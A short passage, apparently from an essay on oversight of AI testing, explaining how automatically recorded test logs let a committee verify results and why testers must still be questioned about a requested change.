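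AI testing has one advantage here, because test software can automatically record every run. A committee with a right to those logs could count the six successes itself, even if the official had made the request by telephone and nobody had kept the draft. The committee would still have to question the testers to find out who asked for the change and why.
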